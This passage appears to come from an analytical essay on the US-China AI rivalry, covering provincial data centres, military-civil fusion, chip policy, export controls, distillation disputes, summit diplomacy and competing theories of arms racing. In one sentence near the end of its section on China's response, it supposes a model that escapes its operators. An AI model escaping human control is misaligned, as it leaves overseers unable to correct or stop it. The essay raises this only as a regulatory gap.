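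At a conference on cities in July 2025, Xi Jinping criticised provinces for pursuing the same industries, asking whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He also criticised officials who count new projects and growth but ignore the debts they leave. In August the state planning agency promised to prevent disorderly competition in AI. In November it warned of a bubble in humanoid robots, which more than 150 Chinese companies were making.

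The International Monetary Fund estimated that companies set up by local governments to borrow on their behalf owed about 60 trillion yuan in 2023, almost half of national income. In November 2024 the central government let local governments exchange 10 trillion yuan of hidden debt for cheaper official bonds. An idle data centre adds to this burden for little return. If a city borrows 2 billion yuan at 3 percent for a centre whose chips last five years, the centre costs about 460 million yuan a year. An hour of computing there costs more than three times as much at 25 percent use as at 80 percent. At such low use, the city has to sell at a loss or leave the machines off.

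Chip investments have a worse history. A company in Wuhan called HSMC planned a 128-billion-yuan chip factory, ran out of money and closed in 2021 without selling a chip. In 2022 investigators detained several managers connected with the national chip fund on suspicion of corruption. The state still opened a larger third fund in 2024. The American controls of 2022 and 2023 explain that decision better than the fund's record does.

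Planners are trying to pool what the provinces built. They want a national computing network that sends work to centres with spare capacity, and they have taken back some authority over where new centres go. Schaefer thinks this is sensible, because more money can do little to speed up chip engineering, while the state can directly reduce waste. The plan also allows some deliberate competition, in which officials may fund several teams for the same technical task and keep the best. They call this "race-track" selection. By the earlier rules, it doesn't count as costly duplication, unlike thirty provinces building similar data centres with no plan to close the losers.

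### Civilian technology for the army

China's policy of merging civilian and military development is called military-civil fusion. Xi made it a national strategy and has led the commission in charge of it since 2017. Şahin sees it as the clearest sign of a state-centred model with high capacity for coordination.

Contract data give some support to this. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied AI contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024, and found that most firms winning repeated contracts came from outside the traditional state defence industry. Many were young. The policy has evidently opened military buying to new suppliers, but many of the contracts were small, and they don't show how well the products work.

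The armed forces have also been in turmoil. In July 2023 the department that buys their equipment asked for tips about corruption going back to 2017. In late 2022 seven men sat on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and Xi has since removed five of them or put them under investigation. The latest is General Zhang Youxia, then its senior vice-chairman, who came under investigation in January 2026. Officers who fear an inquiry have a reason to avoid new suppliers and unusual contracts. This may have slowed buying, but the official strategies that Şahin studied would not show it.

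Military-civil fusion has another drawback, because foreign governments can't easily tell which Chinese companies work for the army. In January 2025 the Pentagon added Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies, over Tencent's objections, and the Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu. Fusion was meant to give the army access to civilian technology, but it has also helped cut civilian companies off from foreign technology. Jervis's security dilemma, usually used for ships or missiles, applies here too.

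### Superintelligence or wide use

China's official documents mostly describe goals other than building artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, though American officials often assume that Chinese leaders are racing to do so. Johanna Costigan notes in the DigiChina forum that the government's work report for 2026 does not mention AGI, and that the five-year plan only encourages research into possible routes to it. She concludes that officials see AGI as worth studying, but as a goal for later. Most of the AI measures in the plan concern factories, hospitals, public services and efficient use of scarce chips.

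Even the one phrase in the plan is ambiguous, because the Chinese term can have two meanings. Liao translates the phrase as exploring pathways toward "artificial general intelligence", while Costigan prefers "general-purpose AI", which describes a tool with many uses and doesn't suggest a humanlike mind.

There is still a serious case that Beijing wants more. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, although the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, had used the term in an April 2023 statement. The planners also intend to study ultra-large computing clusters, which are useful mostly for training big models. The plan's research goals also include a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", in EUCLERA's translation, so Costigan's phrase isn't quite the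 only one of its kind.

Chinese companies are more open about pursuing AGI and superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, says he wants to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a path to superintelligence in September 2025. The state lends to such companies, buys from them and lets them continue. It may not need its own superintelligence programme if private firms are already trying to build superintelligence.

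Chinese leaders who wanted superintelligence would also have a reason to keep quiet, since announcing it would invite tighter American controls. That argument is hard to test on its own, because any silence could count as evidence for it. But large clusters are harder to hide than intentions, and the Horinger data centre is much smaller than the biggest American one.

The plan's timing somewhat weakens the case for wide use. Officials drafted it before Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and before AI solved several famous mathematical problems that autumn. If leaders change their beliefs suddenly, a document from March may no longer describe what they think. But wide use is the better reading of the period up to the middle of 2026, because the budgets and targets match the documents.

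China's government has not ordered companies to pool their best chips in one project, bought every foreign chip it can get, or stopped companies from releasing their strongest models to the public. Any of these would be evidence for the opposite conclusion.

### Disagreement inside the Party

The Chinese Communist Party publishes its decisions but leaves out who objected. Historians can follow the British Cabinet's arguments of 1938 because its minutes survive, but if the Politburo has similar arguments, outsiders won't learn of them for decades.

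Outsiders do get some clues about China's internal policymaking. Repeated warnings from top leaders, such as Xi's remark about the provinces, usually mean that lower officials aren't complying. Agencies and companies also have different interests. The planning and industry ministries want customers for Chinese chips, AI companies want the best chips they can buy, and the internet regulator worries about what the public sees from AI models. Bargaining among them is a likely reason that policy on Nvidia chips swung between refusal and limited approval in the winter of 2025 to 2026. But officials may also have been using the delay as leverage with Washington, and outsiders can't easily tell the two apart.

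Scholars close to the government give another partial view. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues for practical cooperation alongside competition and finds it remarkable that the two governments had gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue. Xiao could not easily publish this if it offended the leadership, so it probably falls within the range of acceptable opinion, though it doesn't show which opinion is prevailing.

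### Content rules and jobs

Since August 2023, China has had rules for companies that offer generative AI to the public. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must register before launch. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of test questions it must not answer, including ones that challenge the political system, and no more than 5 percent of harmless ones. Meeting both limits takes time and staff, which is a greater burden for a small company than for Alibaba.

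The rules slow products more than research. They don't apply to models that a company develops or uses internally, so a laboratory can train a model without registering it first. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, describes a wider approach, trigger-based regulation, in which officials tolerate a new technology until a visible problem appears and then intervene quickly. The government can also write rules early to help a technology develop. Driverless taxis now run in more than 20 Chinese cities, compared with six in the United States, partly because regulators set up areas where companies could test them.

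Jobs are a harder problem for leaders who want AI everywhere. In its proposal for the five-year plan, the Party's Central Committee admitted that employment and income growth were under "considerable pressure", in the translation that CSET published as *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party*. The plan sets a ceiling of 5.5 percent for urban unemployment. The rate averaged about 5.2 percent in 2025, so in an urban workforce of roughly 500 million, only about 1.5 million more people out of work would push it to the ceiling.

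Officials have begun to limit how firms replace workers with AI. In December 2025, labour authorities in Beijing publicised a case in which arbitrators ruled that a company had unlawfully dismissed a worker whose job had gone to AI. The next month, the labour ministry promised a policy on AI and employment. Drivers in Wuhan had complained in 2024 that driverless taxis were taking their income, but the taxis kept spreading to other cities. So far, fear of unemployment has changed how firms may dismiss people but has done little to slow the technology.

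### Turning down Nvidia

Although China is short of computing power, it has discouraged its companies from buying the best chips that the United States will sell them. In July 2025, weeks after the United States allowed sales of the H20 again, the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had hidden controls. Officials then advised companies against buying it. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new state-funded data centres could no longer use foreign AI chips. When the United States agreed to sell the H200, Chinese authorities first blocked it and later approved some purchases.

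The companies themselves wanted the chips, and Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that they had ordered more than 2 million H200s, although Nvidia had only about 700,000 in stock. By Epoch AI's figures, China then had the equivalent of roughly 2 million H100s, and the H200 has about the same raw computing power as the H100. The stock alone would have added about a third to the country's AI computing power, and the full order would have roughly doubled it. But in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" as the Chinese tried to build their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought those chips were probably many years behind.

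Beijing's reasons are better than they first seem. American reversals on H20 exports showed that a company that built its data centres around Nvidia could lose its supplier at any time. Chinese chipmakers also need customers to pay for their next designs and find the faults in their current ones.

Whether this is worth the lost computing power depends on how long the supply would last and how soon computing power matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nvidia chips would add 40 units of computing power in each of the next two years, but that Chinese chipmakers would lose customers and so make 12 fewer units in each of the following five. Buying would then gain China 80 units and lose it 60 if sales continued, but gain only 40 and still lose 60 if Washington stopped sales after a year. In this example, buying is worthwhile only if the chance of a cut-off is below one half. After 2025,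 a Chinese official could easily have thought the chance was higher.

The calculation changes if the first years matter most. Leaders who expected superintelligence to decide everything by 2028 would take the 80 units and worry about their chipmakers afterwards. China's reluctance to buy Nvidia chips is therefore some of the best evidence that its leaders were not planning for the race to be decided early, though it isn't conclusive. The Chinese government approved some purchases, and Chinese companies could rent American chips in data centres abroad, at least until the US government moved to restrict that in November 2026. A state could also publicly refuse chips while making sure its best laboratories got enough of them.

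### Controlling AI exports

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

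This will slow Chinese firms somewhat. They compete abroad partly by releasing models openly, and even a simple licence adds delay in a market where a model can be out of date within three months. The government gains more control over technology and expertise that might leave China. It had already shown this concern in January 2026, when it began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company founded by Chinese developers.

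The draft also suggests that officials now think Chinese AI is worth keeping from others, which would have made little sense when China was mostly copying. If the final list covers new open-weight releases strictly, foreign developers will lose access to the best free models. The draft's narrow exemptions make that look unlikely for now.

### The distillation dispute

The main American complaint about Chinese AI companies has become that they copy American models through distillation. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competitors. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard method during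 talks in July.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese developers have a motive to play distillation down, and American officials have a motive to emphasize it, since doing so implies that China narrowed the gap by stealing and that a crackdown would restore the American lead.

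If Chinese companies rely heavily on distillation, an American slowdown would also slow them, because they'd have fewer new answers from American models to learn from. American politicians who say that China stole its progress and would also race ahead if America paused are probably exaggerating one of the two claims. For Chinese leaders, heavy reliance on distillation would be the same kind of dependence they are trying to end in chips. They have subsidised a replacement for Nvidia, but they can't easily do the same for the leading American models without building equally good ones.

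### Chinese views of the American slowdown

When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Chinese commentators mostly saw a plan to hold China back. Qi (2026) collected their reactions in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* for Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said the leader always wants everyone else to slow down when staying ahead gets harder, and predicted that no company would slow down. Li Yong, a researcher at a trade association, thought American companies were using the risk of runaway AI as an excuse for investments that had not given them a decisive lead.

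They could point out that Amodei had also asked Washington to tighten chip controls and act against distillation. Chinese readers therefore saw a call for restraint alongside measures aimed only at China. Parrack's case for pacing, which rests on the American lead in computing power, looks even less friendly from Beijing. Some supporters of an American pause defend it by promising that China will not catch up.

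Global Times chooses its experts, so their agreement is better evidence of the official line than of Chinese opinion. The Foreign Ministry was milder. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and asked all countries to develop AI for the benefit of everyone. Neither he nor the experts offered to slow China's AI development.

### The summits and the dialogue

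The United States and China held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. The talks produced no joint statement, according to Geopolitechs in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America mainly led the Chinese team, with the technical ministries in support, which suggests that Beijing cared most about steadying relations. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments held no further AI dialogue for two years.

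Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump was less enthusiastic in an interview about the trip, saying it was hard to put up guardrails while competing. In September, Chinese and US officials discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi then visited Washington and said that AI must always remain under human control.

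At the September summit, the U.S. and Chinese governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough but reported that analysts valued the working groups. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what either side would have to tell the other.

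The two governments used different names. The White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints beside the American one, uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. Two days after Xi went home, a Chinese official described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

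On the public evidence, the promised dialogue has probably not met, unless the leaders' own discussion of AI counts. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi met there for an hour on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi asked for more coordination on AI security risks. Neither that account nor Bessent's interview the next day mentions a separate session of experts.

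Bessent also said that day that both presidents had agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. This would go further than the 2024 nuclear pledge. The Chinese account contains only a general statement that AI should stay under human control and does not refer to the military. Neither side has said how anyone would check compliance.

Progress on everything else was also slow. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI on the same day as the meeting. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

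Rivalry explains part of the delay. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI vital to competition, which makes joint action very difficult. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* blames government bureaucracy, arguing that agreement between leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" unless each side has agencies that can test models, set thresholds and follow up. This explanation fits the 2026 talks well, since the Treasury led for the United States and AI came up alongside tariffs and soybeans.

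Chinese scholars have proposed narrower cooperation than a grand bargain. One of them, quoted in the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and proposes exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and a way to report incidents. She warns that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. That danger exists even if neither government slows AI development, so reducing it is a good place to start. Xi has asked for coordination more often than Trump, but China is behind and has less to lose by asking.

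### Coding the Chinese case

The next table applies the same rules as for the United States.

| Condition | Main evidence | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Elite consensus | Annual work reports have promoted AI Plus since March 2024, and budgets have followed | High on wide use and self-reliance, unknown on superintelligence |
| Elite cohesion | Xi has removed or investigated most of the military leadership | Unknown |
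| Extractive capacity | China reached its 2030 target for wind and solar power in 2024, and large companies obey its orders | High |
| Social cohesion | Polls are unreliable, and the state breaks up organised protest | Unknown |
| Regime vulnerability | Leaders dropped strict Covid controls weeks after protests in late 2022, but no election threatens them | Mixed |

Elite cohesion is the hardest code to justify. When investigators remove a general for corruption, outsiders can't tell whether Xi faces hostile factions or is strong enough to dismiss anyone he likes. Extractive capacity is also less certain than it looks, since taxes bring in a modest share of national income and local governments are deep in debt. But solar power shows what the state can organise. Jeremy Wallace, in the DigiChina forum, lists 950 gigawatts of new solar capacity over five years, a total that would have seemed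 implausible when the period began.

Of the three columns that matter, only cohesion is unknown, so the rules predict one of two outcomes. Leaders who agree to accelerate and have high capacity should produce sustained acceleration if they are cohesive, and costly duplication if they aren't. China shows both outcomes. Its chip programme and power supply have grown steadily through several years of American controls, while its provinces have repeatedly duplicated one another's data centres.

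However, the duplication isn't clear evidence of low cohesion. The theory expects duplication when agencies or regions feud, but Chinese provincial officials copied one another because they were too eager to follow Beijing, which had told all of them that AI was important and then judged them partly by their projects. A government can apparently also waste money because its leaders agree, a case the table doesn't include.

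The national computing network will be a better test of cohesion. If it fills the idle centres within two or three years, the central government can discipline its provinces. If each province finds reasons not to share its chips, cohesion is probably lower than the official documents suggest.

### Where the response fits the threat

China's drive to make its own chips seems proportionate to the threat. The United States has repeatedly cut off supplies since 2022, and Chinese leaders had good evidence that it would do so again. The third chip fund may waste a good part of its money, as the earlier ones did, but a country that expects an embargo has to pay for some bad factories to get a few good ones. The reluctance to buy Nvidia chips is defensible for the same reason, but it's the decision most likely to look like a mistake later. If the next two years matter more than the following ten,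 Chinese officials will have refused a third more computing power when they needed it most.

AI Plus also suits a country with many factories and few chips, since running a model usually takes less computing power than training one. In the earlier calculation, spreading AI through the economy was a cheap benefit that a government could easily neglect, but Beijing hasn't neglected it. The 90 percent target is risky because local officials who once built data centres to meet a target can now report AI agents that nobody uses.

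The provincial data centres were an overreaction, and Xi's question shows that he saw the problem by mid-2025. The push to build them came more from local officials than from fear of the United States. The waste hurts China mainly through debt and has had little effect on the rivalry.

China seems to be underreacting to the technology itself, though it regulates AI more than the United States does. Its binding rules deal mostly with what a model outputs to the public. They give little protection against a model that helps someone attack a power grid, or one that escapes its operators. Trigger-based regulation makes this worse for open-weight models. Officials can order a website to close within hours, but once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can take it back. This is already true of GLM-5.3, which can write working browser attacks. Moonshot weakened that ability in its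 own model before release, which suggests that the precaution is practical. China could require it of every large Chinese developer without losing much ground in the race with the United States, and without an agreement with Washington.

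## Rival explanations and objections

American companies would probably be building data centres regardless of what Congress did, and almost any government in Beijing would want its own chips after the recent American export controls. If simpler theories can explain both, a theory with five domestic conditions has to explain something they can't.

### Great powers that arm on time

Structural realists can reply that domestic politics explains only a few exceptions. *Balancing in Neorealism* (Parent and Rosato 2015) finds that over the past two centuries great powers typically avoided alliances but consistently armed and copied their rivals' military advances. Parent and Rosato reason that states that must help themselves prefer their own arms, because another state controls an ally's forces.

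In a 2018 exchange of letters with Fiammenghi and others about neoclassical realism, Rosato and Parent reported that great powers reacted promptly to others' buildups and innovations about 80 percent of the time between 1816 and 1990. They found only six clear cases of balancing by alliance, five of them in wartime. They complain that neoclassical realists offer no systematic evidence for their claim that states balance badly.

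The figure depends on what counts as a prompt reaction. Britain's slow rearmament in the 1930s could count as a failure, or as a success if ministers were buying time, as Ripsman and Levy think.

An 80 percent success rate also doesn't show that domestic politics is unimportant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that great powers faced 100 buildups and failed to respond to 20. If their leaders disagreed in 12 of the failures and 16 of the successes, divided governments failed 43 percent of the time and united ones 11 percent. If leaders instead disagreed in 12 of the failures and 48 of the successes, both kinds of government failed 20 percent of the time, and disagreement would not help explain the failures.

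Structural realism predicts that Washington and Beijing will each respond promptly to the other's advances in AI, whoever is in office. China has done roughly that by building its own chips and training models much like the American ones. American chip sales to China fit less well, because Washington restricted the H20 and reversed the decision three months later, when the distribution of power had hardly changed. A structural realist could say that a country so far ahead in computing power can safely sell some chips, but this wouldn't explain the reversal.

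Kevin Narizny, a political scientist who took part in the 2018 exchange, objects that the 80 percent figure doesn't explain how states decide what they want. This matters for AI because leaders can't tell from a rival's progress whether they should pursue superintelligence or better factories.

### The cost of reorganising

Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, argues that whether states adopt new weapons depends on what adoption requires. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and a military organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. If the price is too high, a state looks for a substitute, such as an alliance. If the armed forces would need deep reorganisation, fewer states adopt the technology.

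Horowitz's theory and neoclassical realism make different predictions when leaders agree and can pay. Neoclassical realism predicts a sustained buildup, while Horowitz's theory still predicts slow adoption if the technology disrupts how the armed forces work. France's tanks in 1939 fit Horowitz's theory better, because the army bought many without adopting a new way of fighting.

Training a frontier model is expensive, but using one is fairly cheap. Horowitz's theory therefore implies that the main obstacle for most armies will be reorganisation. An army that lets software sort its intelligence has to retrain analysts and decide who may approve a strike. Officers whose jobs would shrink have a reason to resist, even if their president is enthusiastic. Public evidence on this is thin, because contracts and budgets show what armed forces buy but little about how units use it.

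It's also hard to measure how easily an organisation can change. Horowitz applied the theory to suicide bombing and used a terrorist group's age as a sign of its flexibility. Critics writing in H-Diplo, an online forum for diplomatic historians, argue that size would be a better sign. The Chinese army's flexibility would be much harder to measure than a terrorist group's.

### Neglecting the spread of AI

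Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks governments focus on the wrong part of the AI race. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, wherever it was invented. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses in most industries and combines well with other inventions. German chemists made many of the famous discoveries of the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts.

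In this theory, diffusion depends on what Ding calls skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, courses and technical associations that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers. Examples include mechanics' institutes with night lectures in early industrial Britain and computer science degrees in the computer age. A government that guards its best laboratories but neglects training would be underreacting, however much it spent. Wellisz (2024) adds in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book, that no country can monopolise a technology of this kind.

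In *Research*, a page of abstracts, Ding describes the military impact of such technologies as broad and delayed, with much of it coming indirectly through higher productivity. A large, well-run programme to train frontier models would therefore be a strong response under neoclassical realism, but a weak one under Ding's theory if hospitals, factories and army depots went on working as before.

On current evidence, Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to develop AI skills. China's AI Plus programme aims for wide use of AI, so Beijing may have chosen the right goal but started from a weaker position. Ding also measured how far China's civilian and defence industries share research, technology, infrastructure and investment, and found that China lags significantly behind the United States. This contradicts Şahin's account, in which civilian technology moves easily into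 the Chinese armed forces. Ding's measure is more convincing because Şahin relied mostly on official plans.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable on Ding's book, raises several objections. Daniel Drezner finds the theory persuasive about the past but "devoid of politics", and doubts that anyone can identify a general-purpose technology in advance. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to specify which institutions work before looking at which countries succeeded.

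David Kang argues in the same roundtable that Japan failed to overtake the United States in the 1980s and 1990s mainly because it was much smaller and too comfortable to reform. Ding replies that Japan reached about 85 percent of American output per person and 71 percent of total American output. Those figures can't come from the same measure, because Japan had about half the American population, and 85 percent per person would give a total of only about 43 percent. The 71 percent figure probably reflects the strong yen of the time, and Kang's point about size looks stronger if the total was closer to 43 percent.

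Ding's account of the politics brings his theory closer to neoclassical realism. Diffusion benefits many people a little each, while dominating one industry benefits a small group that can organise. Snyder reasons the same way about steelmakers and taxpayers. Drezner adds that the benefits of diffusion may take decades to arrive, longer than any politician can wait. Domestic politics would therefore lead governments to neglect diffusion, and the two theories disagree mainly about what the right response would have been.

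### Companies that set the pace

The simplest rival explanation is that governments play only a small part in the race. Companies and investors decide how much to build and when to release a model, and officials respond. In the United States, private spending on AI is far larger than public spending, and the federal government began reviewing models only after Anthropic announced Mythos.

Historical arms buildups are a poor guide to an AI race because governments were the main customers for battleships and bombers. AI companies sell mostly to private customers, so they don't have to wait for government orders.

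If companies set the pace, spending should depend more on expected profits than on the rival's progress. This is probably true in the United States but probably not in China, where the state pays for much of the building and officials held back purchases of Nvidia chips that companies wanted. The explanation also fits poorly with the events of September 2026, when heads of leading American laboratories asked for a slowdown and the government refused to impose one.

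Even if companies set the pace, governments still have a role. Ding and Allan Dafoe argue that officials should treat a technology as strategic when companies or armed forces, acting alone, would not do what is best for the country. This includes cases where a country depends on a foreign supplier or many users need the same infrastructure. By that standard, a government could be right to leave most of the AI industry alone but still underreact by neglecting power lines.

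The accounts are easier to tell apart in events that have not happened yet.

| Account | A Chinese model becomes the world's best | Investors stop funding AI, but the rivalry continues |
|---|---|---|
| Structural realism | Washington responds quickly, whoever governs | Governments replace the lost money |
| Horowitz | Armed forces that can reorganise adopt similar models | Use continues where forces have already reorganised |
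| Ding | Little changes unless use of the model spreads | Little is lost if skills and use keep spreading |
| Firm-led account | American companies respond if they might lose customers | The effort shrinks, especially in the United States |
| Neoclassical realism | Washington responds strongly, because a clear threat leaves less room for disputes | Governments replace the money only if leaders agree and can raise it |

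A Chinese lead would do little to distinguish structural from neoclassical realism, because both predict a strong American response. A collapse in investment would be a much better test.

### Whether the theory can be wrong

Critics have attacked neoclassical realism almost since it got its name. In *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, Legro and Moravcsik (1999) say a realist theory should rest on three assumptions: states act rationally in a world without a government above them, their goals are fixed and in conflict, and their material resources determine who gets what. On these assumptions, states in similar positions should extract similar shares of their resources.

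Legro and Moravcsik object that Zakaria explains the weakness of the American state by institutions, parties, ideology, culture and race, without any general theory of when a state is strong. Almost any level of resource extraction would therefore fit his account. They also think Snyder's explanation based on coalitions belongs to liberal theory, which in international relations starts from what groups inside a society want. In their view, realism has become so broad that it excludes only "a few intellectual scarecrows", such as outright irrationality.

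Feaver, Hellmann and three other scholars replied the next year in *Brother, Can You Spare a Paradigm?*, but disagreed about the best defence. Schweller asks whether the label matters if the research is good. Taliaferro says that leaders' beliefs have no effect of their own and only pass on pressure from the outside world. William Wohlforth points out that Waltz himself would fail the test, since he counted "political stability and competence" as part of a state's power.

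Peter Feaver's reply, the most useful for judging governments, is that realists expect some states to ignore the distribution of power for domestic reasons and to suffer for it. But this argument becomes circular if analysts call a policy unwise because it failed. Feaver concedes that realists have no agreed measure of suffering. Hitler's Germany clearly suffered for its choices, but it's much less clear whether the United States suffered for its interventions after the Cold War.

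Narizny (2017), in *On Systemic Paradigms and Domestic Politics*, calls neoclassical realism incoherent and unnecessary and advises scholars to abandon it. Taliaferro, Lobell and Ripsman replied in letters in 2018. They say that states put security first, but that leaders in immediate danger of losing power may temporarily trade some of it away if they believe the damage will be small. They cite Australia, France, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, which all joined the American "war on terror" despite their different politics, as evidence that outside pressure matters.

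Narizny replied that the United States only had to persuade Australia but had to pay Pakistan, so domestic politics still affected how much it paid. Narizny also asked what "immediate" means, since a British government can fall at any time and an American president faces congressional elections every two years. The coding rules for AI use a cut-off of one year, which is arbitrary but at least fixed. They don't resolve Narizny's other objection, that the exception depends on what leaders privately believe about the damage.

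For judging AI policy, whether the theory can be wrong matters much more than whether it deserves the name "realism". Brian Rathbun offers a sensible middle position, that any school can use domestic politics but must fit such variables into its own logic. For a realist, that would mean using only conditions that affect how a state responds to outside pressure. A state's ability to extract resources from its society easily qualifies, but a shipyard's wish for steady orders doesn't, even though it helped shape the German fleet.

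### Few cases and known failures

The list of conditions keeps growing. Meibauer and colleagues, who favour the approach, note that scholars have also used regime type, media pressure, culture, identity and beliefs. Five conditions that can each be high or low give 32 combinations, and adding "mixed" as a third value gives 243. A researcher who studies eight buildups in depth can cover at most eight of these combinations.

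More detailed models worsen the shortage of test cases. If the four elements that Borges and colleagues describe (capacity, shock, reassessment and trial in battle) were each present half the time, independently, all four would occur together in one case in 16. The model might still be right, but testing it would take a long time.

Schweller also chose states that had responded badly, so his study has no successful governments to compare them with. Zakaria's study is better designed because it includes opportunities that the United States took as well as those it passed up, but all 54 opportunities come from one country.

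Analysts also know the outcome of each case when they judge whether its leaders agreed. A historian who knows that France fell in 1940 will notice every quarrel in the French cabinet. One remedy is to have one group rate the leaders' agreement using only cabinet papers written before a certain date, while another group rates the response without seeing the papers. This would be hard for the 1930s, because every historian knows the outcome, but it could work for obscure buildups. It can't fully remove this bias from the American and Chinese codes either, because anyone who applies the rules in December 2026 already knows what both governments did.

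### How AI differs from battleships and missiles

Even a well-tested theory of arms buildups might not transfer to AI. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* gives two reasons. AI has civilian as well as military uses, and it depends on private companies and global supply chains.

Civilian uses make overreaction cheaper and harder to detect. If Britain had built four battleships too many in 1909, it could have done little with them except scrap them. The owner of an unnecessary data centre can rent it out, though its chips will be out of date in a few years. Overreaction is also harder to detect because analysts can't separate military from civilian computing when the same chips may serve both a bank and an air force.

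Private ownership blurs the line between rivals in an AI race. In 1909, the British Admiralty could easily tell which dreadnoughts were German, but Ding describes how foreign investment and mobile engineers create companies that officials struggle to classify as domestic or foreign. Manus, whose sale to Meta was reviewed by Beijing, is an example.

Fast copying shortens any lead. A large warship took years to build, whereas the best Chinese models trail the American ones by only months. A government that neglects model development can therefore recover much faster than Britain could in 1938, which makes underreaction less harmful. But a country that copies a model still needs data centres to run it for millions of users. A lead would also last longer if AI did most AI research, since the leader's models would help build their successors.

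The biggest difference is that AI can endanger the country that builds it, though weapons have sometimes done this too. Ding traces several military accidents to software design, including cases in 2003 when American Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft. Ding blames decisions made long before the battle, often by contractors who had little contact with the soldiers who would use the system. An army that rushes AI into service could make the same kind of mistake and discover it years later.

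Nuclear weapons are a closer match to AI than warships are, because an accident with a rival's bomb could harm everyone. For this reason the United States sometimes helped its rivals with safety. According to Ding's research, it shared basic nuclear safety technologies with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. It withheld more complex ones from China in the 1990s but shared them with Russia from 1994 to 2007. The complex technologies were harder to share because scientists had to work closely together to pass on practical knowledge, without revealing secrets. An alert about a dangerous incident is simple enough to send to a rival. Methods for controlling a frontier model are probably more like the complex technologies, so American and Chinese engineers might have to work together for years before they could share them.
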